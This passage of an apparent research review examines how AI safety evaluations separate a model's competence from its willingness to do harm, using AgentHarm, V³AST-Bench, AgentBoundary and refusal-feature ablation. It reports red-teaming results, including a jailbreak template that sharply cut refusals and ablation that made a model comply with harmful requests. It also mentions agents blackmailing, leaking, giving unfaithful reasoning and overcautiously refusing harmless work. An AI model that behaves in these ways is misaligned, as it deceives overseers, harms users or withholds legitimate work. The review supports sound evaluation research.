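Research on written reasoning shows that a measure can depend on ability while having almost no correlation with it. Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of steps, before they answer. Evaluators would like to read these steps to find out why a model did something, but that works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer.

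*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) examined a simple measure that Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023. A model answers each multiple-choice question twice, once with written reasoning and once without. If the two answers match, the model apparently did not need the reasoning, which may then be a justification made up afterwards. The model's unfaithfulness score is the share of its answers that stay the same.

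Bentham and colleagues applied the measure to three families of models on eight benchmarks. In a linear fit, accuracy explained only 2.5% of the variation in unfaithfulness (R² = 0.025), so the two seemed unrelated. However, some of the small models tended to choose the same letter whatever the question. This bias kept their answers the same, which the measure counted as unfaithful reasoning.

To correct for models' preference for particular answer letters, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and recorded how often a model chose the same letter as before. They then divided the unfaithfulness score by this rate. After the correction, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the score, and the more accurate models appeared less faithful.

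Two extreme cases, with four options per question, show why. A model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning and chooses the same letter after every shuffle, so its corrected score is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that always answers correctly also gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but after a shuffle the right answer has the same letter only a quarter of the time. Its corrected score is therefore 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, whether its written reasoning is honest or invented.

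Weak and strong models both scored high on the original measure, weak ones because they favoured certain answer letters and strong ones because they could answer without writing out their reasoning. This hid the measure's link with accuracy. Bentham and colleagues removed the effect of letter preferences, which exposed the effect of strong models' ability, and they advised against using the measure to judge faithfulness.

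The earlier work compared whole models. In July 2026, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi asked the same question about individual pieces of reasoning in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. Human annotators had labelled about 1,300 examples from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 unfaithful examples, 69% ended in a wrong answer.

A detector of unfaithful reasoning can score well just by identifying wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it would rate a random unfaithful example as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rating examples only by whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, and none of the purpose-built metrics did better. A language model prompted to judge the reasoning, without access to the correct answer, scored 0.782.

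They then separated the examples with correct answers from those with wrong ones, so correctness was constant within each group and could not help a detector. The judge scored 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones, so it was detecting more than error. The best metrics scored between 0.63 and 0.67 on correct answers. On wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning was, no metric did detectably better than chance, although the samples were too small to exclude a modest effect.

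One well-known metric removes steps from the reasoning one at a time and treats the reasoning as more faithful if the model then becomes less sure of its answer. Overall it scored 0.349, significantly worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has truly solved a problem can often recover the answer when a step is missing, so its competence lowers its score. A model that has invented steps to justify an answer may depend on them more.

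The human labels may contain some of the confound. Annotators could probably see whether an answer was right, and may have been more likely to call the reasoning behind a wrong one unfaithful. To avoid this, Angdembay and colleagues built another set of examples without human labels. They took problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again with a hint at the correct answer. They counted the reasoning as unfaithful if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They compared these cases with problems that the model had solved unaided, so every answer in the set was correct. The step-removal metric still pointed the wrong way, scoring 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for another. But the problems solved unaided were probably easier, so this comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of competence either.

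### From many models to one

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure something else. The correlation for ETHICS is 82.2%, which gives 0.68 when squared, so about a third of the variation in the models' ranks has no linear connection with the capability score. Some of that third is noise, but some may be a real difference in what the models learned about ethics. Capability may not have caused all of the other two-thirds, since the models also differed in safety training.

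The size of a correlation also depends on how much the models differ in ability. Suppose that a safety score is the sum of a part that comes from competence, C, and an unrelated part that comes from propensity, P, with a standard deviation of 2 for P (these figures are invented). In a group of very unequal models, where C has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between the safety score and competence is

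3 / √(3² + 2²) ≈ 0.83.

In a group of similar models, where C has a standard deviation of 0.5, it is

0.5 / √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 0.24.

The benchmark is the same in both groups, and a one-point gain in competence raises the safety score by one point in both. Yet the benchmark would appear to measure capability in the first group and something else in the second. The 2024 chat models varied widely in capability, so a study of only the latest models from leading companies could find much lower correlations with the same benchmarks.

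A low correlation is even weaker evidence that a benchmark measures safety. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would correlate with capability only by chance. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Showing that requires other evidence, such as agreement with a different test of the same propensity, or scores that shift after a change that should alter the propensity.

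The correlation between capability and safe behaviour can also vary by company. On the larger panel, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI tended to avoid blackmail and leaking more, with correlations of +0.71 for Anthropic and +0.59 for OpenAI. The correlation was −0.90 for Alibaba's Qwen models and −1.00 for Mistral's. Each group had only four to eight models, and a perfect reversal among four models happens by chance one time in 24. Models with almost the same composite score could also behave very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-V3 in only 19%. Differences in safety training, or in skills that MMLU and GPQA do not test, may explain the gap.

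None of these correlations shows how a model's safety score would change if a developer made it more capable and changed nothing else. Scores on a safety benchmark could be uncorrelated with capability across 40 models, and any one model's score could still change if that model became more capable. Similarly, amphetamine changes both activity and immobility in rats, although the two are barely related among untreated animals.

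## How could a matched capability baseline be built?

An evaluator could write a harmless version of each harmful task, called a matched benign task, that needs the same tools and steps, and give both versions to a model before and after a change. If the model gets worse at both, it may only have lost competence. If it completes fewer harmful tasks but just as many harmless ones, lost competence is a poor explanation for the drop. Matched benign tasks are one of four kinds of capability baseline, which the table orders from the loosest match to the tightest.

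| Baseline | What the evaluator measures | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General composite | Average score on broad tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning | A general collapse in ability | Loss of a particular skill that the harmful tasks need |
| Test in the same domain | Success at ordinary tasks of the same type, such as operating websites | Loss of the basic skills for that type of work | Differences in length, tools or difficulty between the ordinary tasks and the harmful ones |
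| Matched benign task | Success at a harmless version of each harmful task | Loss of the skills those tasks need, if the match is close | Whether the model failed or refused, unless the evaluator records attempts |
| Comparison intervention of equal size | The safety score after an unrelated change that alters the model just as much | The possibility that any change this large would have had the same effect | Which ability or inclination changed |

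An evaluator can combine a comparison intervention with any of the other three baselines, because it is a second change to the model and they are extra tests.

### General tests and tests in the same domain

General composites take the least work to build because the benchmarks already exist. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, used one to check a method that adjusts a reasoning model's internal activity when a prompt seems to be leading towards unsafe output. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the method cut unsafe outputs by an average of 40.8%. The model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general benchmarks, so it had clearly not stopped working.

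However, an average score can hide uneven losses across tasks. A smaller model in the same experiment kept its mathematics score, but its score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell more. Li and colleagues also found that one variant of the method could make the larger model produce degenerate text even when the safety judge's score looked favourable.

Small losses also compound over a long task. Suppose an agent must get 15 steps right in a row and cannot recover from a mistake (these figures are invented). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86% of the tasks it attempts. At 97%, it finishes 63%. A test of single questions might show a loss of only two percentage points, while the agent completes about a quarter fewer harmful tasks. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the drop would usually be smaller.

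A test in the same domain involves some of the same long sequences of steps, so it should detect more of this loss. It can still miss a skill that matters for the harmful tasks. In *WASP*, for example, two agents with similar success on ordinary web tasks differed greatly in how often they finished an attack.

### Paired tasks in AgentHarm

The main existing example of matched benign tasks is *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). It contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation, and a harmless version of each on a similar topic. In one harmful task, the agent must find a hosting service and write a simple website where people can buy and sell illegal drugs anonymously. In the harmless version, the website sells handmade crafts. Both versions require the same four search tools, and the same program grades them.

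The researchers then expanded the set to 440 by leaving details out of some tasks and adding hints to others. The tools are simulated, so an agent that tries to send an email gets a realistic reply, but no email goes out.

For each task, the grading program checks a list of conditions, such as whether the agent used the tools in the right order or wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether a phishing email is plausible. An agent that meets only some of the conditions earns partial credit. A separate language model records refusals, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could also calculate a non-refusal score, the average over tasks the agent did not refuse. They worded the harmless tasks to avoid refusals, in order to measure ability alone.

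Some pairs match less closely than the two websites. In another harmful task, the agent looks for a passport forger on the dark web and emails an order. In the harmless version, it finds the website of a UK consular office and emails a report of a lost passport. Both tasks involve searching, reading a page and sending an email, but the pages differ and one search may be easier.

Even so, the harmless tasks reveal differences that a general composite would miss. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, had a non-refusal score of 38.6% on them, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had 67.7%. General tests of knowledge would have ranked the two models the other way round. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed during development that Llama models often failed to write tool calls in the required format, which would lower their scores on harmful and harmless tasks alike.

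### Why attempts need a separate record

The formula for completed harm applies to both versions of a task:

harm score = harmful attempt rate × completion rate

harmless success = harmless attempt rate × completion rate.

If the pairs match well, the completion rate is the same in both lines. Suppose a model attempts half of the harmful tasks and all of the harmless ones, and completes 80% of what it attempts. A developer then changes the model in one of three ways (all figures are invented).

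| | Harmful attempts | Harmless attempts | Completion rate | Harm score | Harmless success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The model becomes less competent | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The model refuses more of everything | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The model refuses more harmful tasks only | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

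The harm score halves in every case. Harmless success stays at 0.80 for the model that has become more selective, but drops to 0.40 both for the model that lost competence and for the one that refuses more of everything. We can therefore identify the selective model from the two scores, but we can't distinguish the other two from each other.

Dividing one line of the formula by the other shows why. The completion rate cancels, which leaves

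harm score ÷ harmless success = harmful attempt rate ÷ harmless attempt rate.

This ratio is 0.5 before the change and stays there if the model loses competence or refuses more of everything. It falls to 0.25 only if the model refuses more of the harmful tasks in particular. An evaluator can therefore use the ratio alone to tell whether a model has become more selective, but has to record attempts to distinguish incompetence from general reluctance.

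The distinction between reluctance and inability matters because reluctance can be easier to reverse. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a standard jailbreak template to the harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals fell from 85.2% to 16.7% and its harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7%. A model that had scored 13.5% through incompetence would have gained little from the template. In *The Autonomy Tax*, defence training made some agents write unreadable actions and others refuse harmless work, so both kinds of failure occur in practice.

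AgentHarm's published figures can be used to check the formula, with the share of tasks not refused as the attempt rate and the non-refusal score as the completion rate.

| Model | Attempt rate | Completion rate | Product | Reported harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.8% | 91.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 90.1% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.8% | 72.2% | 10.7% | 14.4% |
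| Claude 3 Opus, forced to use a tool | 15.5% | 84.0% | 13.0% | 29.5% |

The formula works well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and badly for Claude 3 Opus when a setting forced it to use a tool. An agent may use a tool or two before it refuses, and the grading program gives it partial credit for those steps. If r is the average score on refused tasks, the full formula is

harm score = a × c + (1 − a) × r.

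For Claude 3 Opus with forced tool use, r is about 20%. The simple formula is exact only if refused tasks score zero.

The completion rate for harmful tasks is also unreliable when a model attempts few of them. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept some tasks private so that developers could not train on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted about 39 of the 264 public test tasks and 35 of the 132 private ones, with completion rates of 91.0% and 37.4%. With the jailbreak template, it attempted more than 80% of each set and its completion rates were 81.9% and 80.7%, so the two sets were about equally difficult for it. The gap without the template may have come from the particular tasks it chose to attempt, or from refusals that the judge mistook for attempts. Harmless versions avoid much of this problem because models attempt nearly all of them.

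### Paired evaluations since AgentHarm

Later evaluations have reused or tightened the design. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes WebDojo, which has 70 harmful tasks on seven websites and 70 harmless tasks with similar instructions. For example, an agent might buy something illegal in one task and something legal in its counterpart. GPT-4o classified all 140 tasks correctly when shown each instruction and the first web page. This check confirms which tasks are harmful, but the two sets may still differ in difficulty.

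AgentHarm was still in use in 2026. In July, *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) tested a defence on 176 harmful AgentHarm requests and their 176 harmless versions. The paper measures the share of requests that the agent handled correctly and the share of harmful requests that it refused. These measures don't show how often the agent refused harmless requests, so an agent that was unwilling to do them could look like one that was unable to. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), from March, gives refusal rates and non-refusal scores for both sets, which is enough to separate all three changes in the worked example.

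*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmless task as an entry requirement. It pairs each of 212 risky tasks for agents that work on software with a harmless "capability twin". In one risky task, the user asks the agent to merge a change into a project, but a required check has failed and the agent is not allowed to bypass it. In the twin, the check passes, so the agent can merge the change. Programs then look for real effects, such as a password reaching an outside server.

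Each agent does both versions of each task four times. A risky task counts towards an agent's harm rate only if the agent completes the twin all four times. The task then counts as harmful if the agent does harm in any of the four risky runs. This standard is strict, because an agent that did harm in 20% of runs at random would do so at least once in four runs 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴).

Under these rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both passed 97.2% of the harmless twins in the same scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol did harm on 63.6% of the tasks that counted, and Qwen3.8-Max on 24.3%. Because the two agents did equally well on the twins, competence is a poor explanation for this 39-point gap.

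The entry requirement has two drawbacks. First, agents end up with different sets of tasks. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, qualified on only 51.9% of the tasks in one scaffold, and those were presumably the easier ones. Second, an agent can fail a twin because it refused, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one twin asks the agent to submit a file of sample settings that are already public, and an agent that blacks out some of them fails out of overcaution rather than inability.

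A risky task and its twin are also not always equally difficult. In one pair, the risky task tests whether the agent will invent a figure that is missing from the data, and the twin gives clearer guidance on how to report the gap honestly. Feng and colleagues say that the two are not perfectly matched.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses four versions of each task, all with the same topic and tools. The versions cover every combination of whether the task looks risky and whether the agent has permission to do it.

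| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Ordinary harmless work | Disguised harm |
| **Looks risky** | Authorised work that resembles harm | Open harm |

One language model judges whether the agent handled the task correctly, and another judges whether its actions caused harm. An agent handles a permitted task correctly by completing it, and can handle a forbidden one correctly by refusing. The suite has 1,000 of these groups, or 4,000 tasks.

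The results show how much the appearance of a harmless task matters. GPT-5.5 avoided harm in 99.5% of the disguised tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky. An evaluator who used the latter as a capability baseline might conclude that GPT-5.5 lacked the skill to do harm. The ordinary version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks, while an "uncensored" version, modified to refuse less, completed 90.2%. Unless the modification also added skill, caution caused most of the ordinary version's failures. The ordinary version's success on permitted tasks that look routine would be a better measure of its competence.

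The automatic judges are a weak point. On a scale from 0 to 3, their scores for how well the agent handled a task were within one point of human scores in 91.0% of comparisons, but a score of 2 passes and a score of 1 fails, so a one-point difference can reverse the result.

### Matching changes inside a model

Some researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Because they can measure the size of each alteration, they can build the most closely matched kind of baseline. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, July 2026) sets out a protocol for comparisons with this kind of baseline.

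A language model represents text at each layer as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes those numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If some features are active mainly when the model refuses, switching them off may make it comply with harmful requests. A simpler method, called dense steering, finds the average difference between the numbers for refused prompts and those for obeyed prompts, then shifts the model's numbers along that direction. Luo and colleagues asked whether switching off features is more precise than dense steering, meaning it changes behaviour more for the same disturbance.

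Luo and colleagues count an output as harmful only if it is both unsafe and coherent. A language model judges whether it is unsafe, and a program checks for signs of broken text, such as repeated phrases. The coherence check is necessary because strongly altering a model can make it produce nonsense that a safety judge still labels unsafe. When they switched off 3,200 features in Google's Gemma 2 9B, only 31% of its outputs were coherent. A person read 30 outputs that the judge had called unsafe and the program had called incoherent, and found no meaningful harmful answer. Of 30 outputs classed as both unsafe and coherent, 25 complied with the harmful request.

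The coherence check stops incoherent answers from being counted as harmful, but an evaluator must also avoid counting them as safe. Suppose safety training reduces coherent harmful answers from 40 in 100 to 20 (invented figures). The other 20 may have become refusals, or the training may have damaged the model so badly that they became incoherent. Reporting incoherent answers separately shows which happened.

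The protocol then compares the two methods in two ways:

- **Matched on effect.** The researchers adjust the strength of each method until both produce the same rate of coherent harmful answers, then compare how much each has damaged the model's knowledge and mathematics. Otherwise, a method could look harmless only because it was too weak to do anything.
- **Matched on size.** They adjust the methods until both change the model's internal numbers by the same proportion, then compare the rates of harmful answers. This shows which method has more effect for a given disturbance.

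Matching the total size of the change was not enough. At a relative change of about 0.3, switching off features in Gemma 2 9B produced 6.6 percentage points more harmful answers than dense steering. But the steering was spread thinly over every layer, while the features were all in one. When Luo and colleagues steered only that layer, the advantage reversed, with steering producing 49.6% harmful answers and switching off features 20.9%. They did not repeat the single-layer comparison on their other models, where switching off features had also beaten steering across all layers.

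The same protocol could test a method meant to make a model safer. If an unrelated alteration of the same size in the same layer reduced harmful answers just as much, the reduction would probably come from general disruption. For safety training, a developer might compare the safety-trained model with a copy trained on unrelated harmless data. The same number of training steps might not change both models equally, so the developer would have to measure how much each had changed from the original.

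A similar problem affects one of the controls that Luo and colleagues used. They switched off 1,600 random features for comparison with 1,600 features linked to refusal. In the larger Gemma 2 27B, switching off the random features changed the model's internal numbers by 2%, compared with 27.5% for the refusal features, so the control matched the number of features but not the size of the change.

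### Reference treatments for models

A capability baseline also needs testing. AI evaluators could use two reference treatments, one known to change only competence and the other known to change only willingness, much as Hibicke and Nichols tried a stimulant and a sedative in their fly test. This is a proposal, and none of the evaluations described above has tested a capability baseline with such a pair. A good baseline should give these results:

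| Reference treatment | Harmful attempts | Harmless attempts | Completion rate, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces competence only | No change | No change | Falls |
| Reduces willingness to do harm only | Fall | No change | No change |

The baseline would be too insensitive to use if success on the harmless tasks stayed the same after a treatment that reduced competence. If success fell after a treatment that reduced only the willingness to do harm, the baseline would be measuring caution as well as ability. Showing that success had not changed would require an equivalence test.

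Evaluators could reduce an agent's competence without altering the model, either by limiting its number of steps or by deleting its record of earlier steps. They would still have to check the attempt rate, because an agent that knew it had few steps left might decline tasks it would otherwise try.

Switching off 1,600 random features in Gemma 2 9B came close to reducing competence alone. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70% to 38%, but it complied with only about 1.5% of harmful requests afterwards, and its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0.7% to 1.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so a baseline that relied on MMLU would have missed the damage. However, Luo and colleagues had selected harmful requests that the model already refused, so its harm score started at zero and could not fall. The experiment therefore could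 not show how much a loss of competence lowers harm. Measuring that would require a model that completes some harmful tasks to begin with.

The simplest way to change a model's willingness is to give it an instruction. Andriushchenko and colleagues told agents to refuse any malicious or illegal request, and GPT-4o's refusals of harmful tasks rose from 48.9% to 82.6%, while its harm score fell from 48.4% to 16.6%. They did not report results for harmless tasks with the same instruction, so it might also have made GPT-4o refuse harmless work or do it worse. Rerunning the harmless tasks with the instruction would be an easy way to check.

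### Which competence to measure

A model may be able to do a task without doing it every time, so an evaluator has to decide whether to measure if the model can do the task or how consistently it does it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured the difference on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

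The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they could solve every group of question variants. But when they had to answer every variant correctly in every run, they solved an average of 85.8% of groups. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do in four tries and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

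Four runs of four variants give 16 answers per group. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The five best models did much better than that, so their errors must have been concentrated in particular groups. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a few that a model usually fails, and the model would look safe on a harmful task that needs the same skill.

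The right measure of competence depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. An evaluator who sees no harm and infers that the agent was unwilling needs to know that it can do the task reliably. Feng and colleagues' rule that an agent must pass the harmless twin four times out of four suits this purpose. An evaluator who argues that an agent is safe because it lacks the ability needs to know the best it can do in several tries, since an attacker can try repeatedly. In AgentHarm, with the jailbreak template and some randomness in its answers, Mistral Large 2 had an average harm score of 67.4%, which rose to 90.8% when Andriushchenko and colleagues took the best of five attempts at each task.

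To find out how much of a change in a safety score comes from competence, an evaluator should score the harmless tasks the same way as the harmful ones. Suppose an agent attempts every harmful task and its completion rate falls from 50% to 25% (invented figures, with independent runs), which halves the average harm score. If a task instead counts as harmful when the agent completes it at least once in four runs, the harm rate falls only from 94% to 68%. A baseline that averaged single runs would then predict too large a drop, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more willing to do harm.

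*Humanity's First Exam* would not be a good baseline for most agents. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but visual perception matters little for an agent that edits code, and every question takes a single reply. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary easy questions. An evaluator can measure reliability more directly by running each matched benign task several times and reporting the average success rate, the share of tasks completed at least once and the share completed every time.

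## Can statistical adjustment replace a matched task?

Statistical adjustment usually cannot replace a matched task. Writing a harmless version of every harmful task takes a lot of work, and an easier method is to regress the safety score on an existing capability score and treat the residual as propensity. But capability scores contain error, so the residual still partly reflects competence. And if the change under study also altered the model's capability, adjusting can produce a spurious effect. Testing one model under two conditions avoids much of this trouble, though a difference in competence can still affect the result.

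### How adjustment works

Analysis of covariance compares two groups' average scores after allowing for a difference between the groups on some other measurement, the covariate. The groups might be models with and without a type of safety training, and the covariate might be a capability baseline. The method first estimates a slope, b, which is the change in the safety score that goes with one extra point of capability among models in the same group. Then

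adjusted difference = difference in safety score − b × difference in capability.

Suppose the trained models score 10 points higher on safety and 5 points lower on capability, and each extra point of capability is associated with a safety score one point lower, so b = −1. The loss of capability then accounts for −1 × −5 = 5 points of the safety gain, and the adjusted difference is 10 − 5 = 5 points.

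Partial correlation applies the same idea to two measurements, x and y, within a single group. It is the correlation that remains after removing whatever a straight line could predict from a third measurement, z:

r(xy, adjusted for z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

Wang and colleagues used a version based on ranks to get their correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to harmful requests.

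### Error in the baseline

Suppose two safety scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with true capability and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If an evaluator could adjust for true capability, the formula's numerator would be 0.64 − 0.64 = 0, which is correct.

In practice the evaluator has only a test of capability. The test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true differences between models. With a reliability of 0.7, the test has a correlation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with true capability, and of 0.8 × 0.84 ≈ 0.67 with each safety score. The partial correlation is then

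(0.64 − 0.67²) / (1 − 0.67²) ≈ 0.35.

The evaluator might conclude that the two safety tests both detect some general disposition to behave safely, when all they share is capability.

Testing more models makes this mistake more likely. The table shows the false partial correlation at each reliability and roughly how often it would be statistically significant.

| Reliability of baseline | False partial correlation | Significant with 20 models | Significant with 100 models |
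|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 9% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 31% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 53% | Over 99% |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem by simulating ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 simulated summer days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed this correlation, but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales wrongly appeared to predict deaths over and above the heat.

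Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the error in each measurement along with the relationships between the things measured. In the example with two safety scores, an evaluator who knew the baseline's reliability was 0.7 could correct for the measurement error and recover the true partial correlation of zero. An evaluator who mistakenly believed the reliability was 0.8 would still find a false correlation of 0.18.

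A baseline can also measure the wrong ability, even if its scores are very consistent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their adjusted results, because their composite leaves out tool use and planning. Error in the composite probably contributed little to their +0.72, because the composite was almost unrelated to resistance to harmful requests.

### Adjusting for something the intervention changed

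Even a perfect baseline can mislead if it is a post-treatment variable, a measurement taken after an intervention that the intervention may itself have changed. Let T be 1 for models that received some safety training and 0 for the others, with the choice made at random. Let U be a trait that nobody measured, such as the quality of the data in a model's original training. Suppose that

capability baseline = U − T

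safety score = U.

The safety training costs each model one point of capability and does nothing for safety. Four models are enough to show what goes wrong.

| Model | U | Safety training | Capability baseline | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | No | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | No | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | Yes | 3 | 4 |

The average safety score is 3.5 with or without the training, so a plain comparison correctly shows no effect. An evaluator who adjusts for capability is in effect comparing models with equal baselines, such as A and D, and finds that the trained one scores one point higher on safety. The formula gives the same result. Within each group, safety rises by one point for each point of capability, so b = 1 and the adjusted difference is 0 − 1 × (−1) = +1.

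More models or better tests would not change this answer. Model D scored 3 on capability even though the training lowered its score by a point, so it must have had better data than A, and better data also made it safer. If the training had instead raised capability by a point, the adjusted effect would have been −1, and useless but harmless training would have looked dangerous.

The evaluator's question was still sensible. An intervention may change a safety score partly through competence, and it is useful to know how much of the effect would remain without that part. Regression can estimate this only if nothing unmeasured influences both competence and the safety score. For language models, such influences could include size, training data and how much care the developer took.

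In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) deliberately produced the problem in an experiment with 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of a judge on Colorado's supreme court. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. The participants were mostly Democrats, and the extra sentence reduced support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

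The researchers then adjusted for how politically distant each participant felt from the judge, which they measured partly with a question asked after the biography. The effect shrank to 0.06 points and was no longer significant. Trump's approval seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to the judge, while it lowered support by 0.46 among the rest. The sentence about Trump had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading it. The adjustment therefore undid the similarity that randomisation had created between the two groups.

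The mistake is common even among researchers who run experiments. Montgomery and colleagues found it in 35 of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. Some adjusted for a post-treatment variable, and others dropped participants based on one, which causes the same bias.

An AI evaluator can make the same mistake with an entry requirement like the one in *V³AST-Bench*, which counts a risky task only if the agent can complete its harmless twin. If safety training damages the agent's abilities and the evaluator applies the rule separately before and after training, only the easier tasks will count afterwards. The evaluator can avoid this by keeping only the tasks whose harmless version the agent completes both before and after, though the result then applies only to those tasks. Pharmacologists cannot do this, because they cannot observe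 the same mouse at the same moment with and without the drug.

Changing a task's difficulty to make performance equal can also introduce bias, because the change is a further intervention. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* discusses this problem in research on how well people judge their own performance. Experimenters in this field often adjust the difficulty until everyone does equally well, hoping that any remaining difference lies in people's self-judgment.

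### Activity as a covariate in the swim test

A laboratory that measures both locomotor activity and immobility in every animal could adjust immobility for activity. Ibrahim and colleagues injected each mouse, recorded its movements for 30 minutes and then put it straight into the water. They reported the effects on activity and immobility separately. The antidepressants they tested changed activity, so using it as a covariate would have meant adjusting for a post-treatment variable.

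Adjusting floating time for open-field crossings could make a sedative look like an antidepressant. Suppose, in an invented example, that naturally vigorous mice move more on land and float less in water, so that each extra line crossed in the open field goes with one second less of floating. A sedative reduces crossings by 20 but does not affect floating. A drugged mouse that crosses as many lines as an undrugged one must be naturally more vigorous, so it will float for 20 seconds less. The adjusted effect is 0 − (−1) × (−20) = −20 seconds, although the true effect is zero.

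Adjustment could also fail to detect a stimulant. In the large study by Feyissa and colleagues, untreated rats' activity was almost uncorrelated with their immobility, so the slope b would be close to zero and the adjustment would subtract almost nothing. If amphetamine cut immobility by 75 seconds purely by making rats move more, the adjusted effect would still be about 75 seconds. The slope is estimated from differences between animals on the same treatment, which need not resemble the changes a drug causes in each animal.

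*Involvement of Sigma-1 Receptors in the Antidepressant-like Effects of Dextromethorphan* reports a simpler test of whether activity and immobility are correlated. This test has a similar weakness if the animals received different doses. A drug that raised activity and lowered immobility through separate mechanisms would make the two correlate, even if the extra activity had no effect on immobility.

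Porsolt's way of reading the two results side by side needs no slope, because it depends only on whether activity rose or fell.

### When adjustment is legitimate

Adjustment works well when researchers assign treatments at random and measure the covariate beforehand. The groups then differ on the covariate only by chance, and adjusting for it removes noise from the outcome. If the covariate correlates with the outcome at r, the experiment needs about 1 − r² times as many subjects for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.8 between earlier capability and the safety score, 36 models would give about the same precision as 100 without adjustment. Measurement error in the covariate makes this reduction in sample size smaller but does not create a false effect.

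A swim test laboratory could use activity in this way if it counted each mouse's movements *before* the injection. But if the correlation were as weak as the one Feyissa and colleagues found, the adjustment would hardly reduce the number of animals needed.

In *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance* (2001), Miller and Chapman argue that psychologists use analysis of covariance too little for reducing noise and too much for comparing groups that already differ. About a third of the grant applications that Miller reviewed for a US government committee proposed a questionable or clearly invalid use of the method. The statistician William Cochran had already written in 1957 that researchers should check that the treatment has not affected the covariate.

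To show how absurd adjusted results can be, Miller and Chapman borrow an example in which the Himalayas, after adjustment for air pressure, are no higher than the Catskills, a modest range in New York State. Air pressure falls with height, so adjusting for it removes the difference the comparison was supposed to measure. Similarly, asking how safe a small model would be if it were as capable as a large one may have no useful answer, because making it that capable would mean building a different model. If every model from one company is more capable than every model from another, the two companies have no equally capable models to compare. The adjusted result then depends on extending a straight line into a range with no data.

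Miller and Chapman are too strict about groups that were not assigned at random. Adjusting for pre-existing differences can reduce bias if researchers have measured everything that influenced both group membership and the outcome. Comparisons between companies' models rarely come close to meeting this condition, because companies do not publish most details of their training.

### Comparing two conditions within one model

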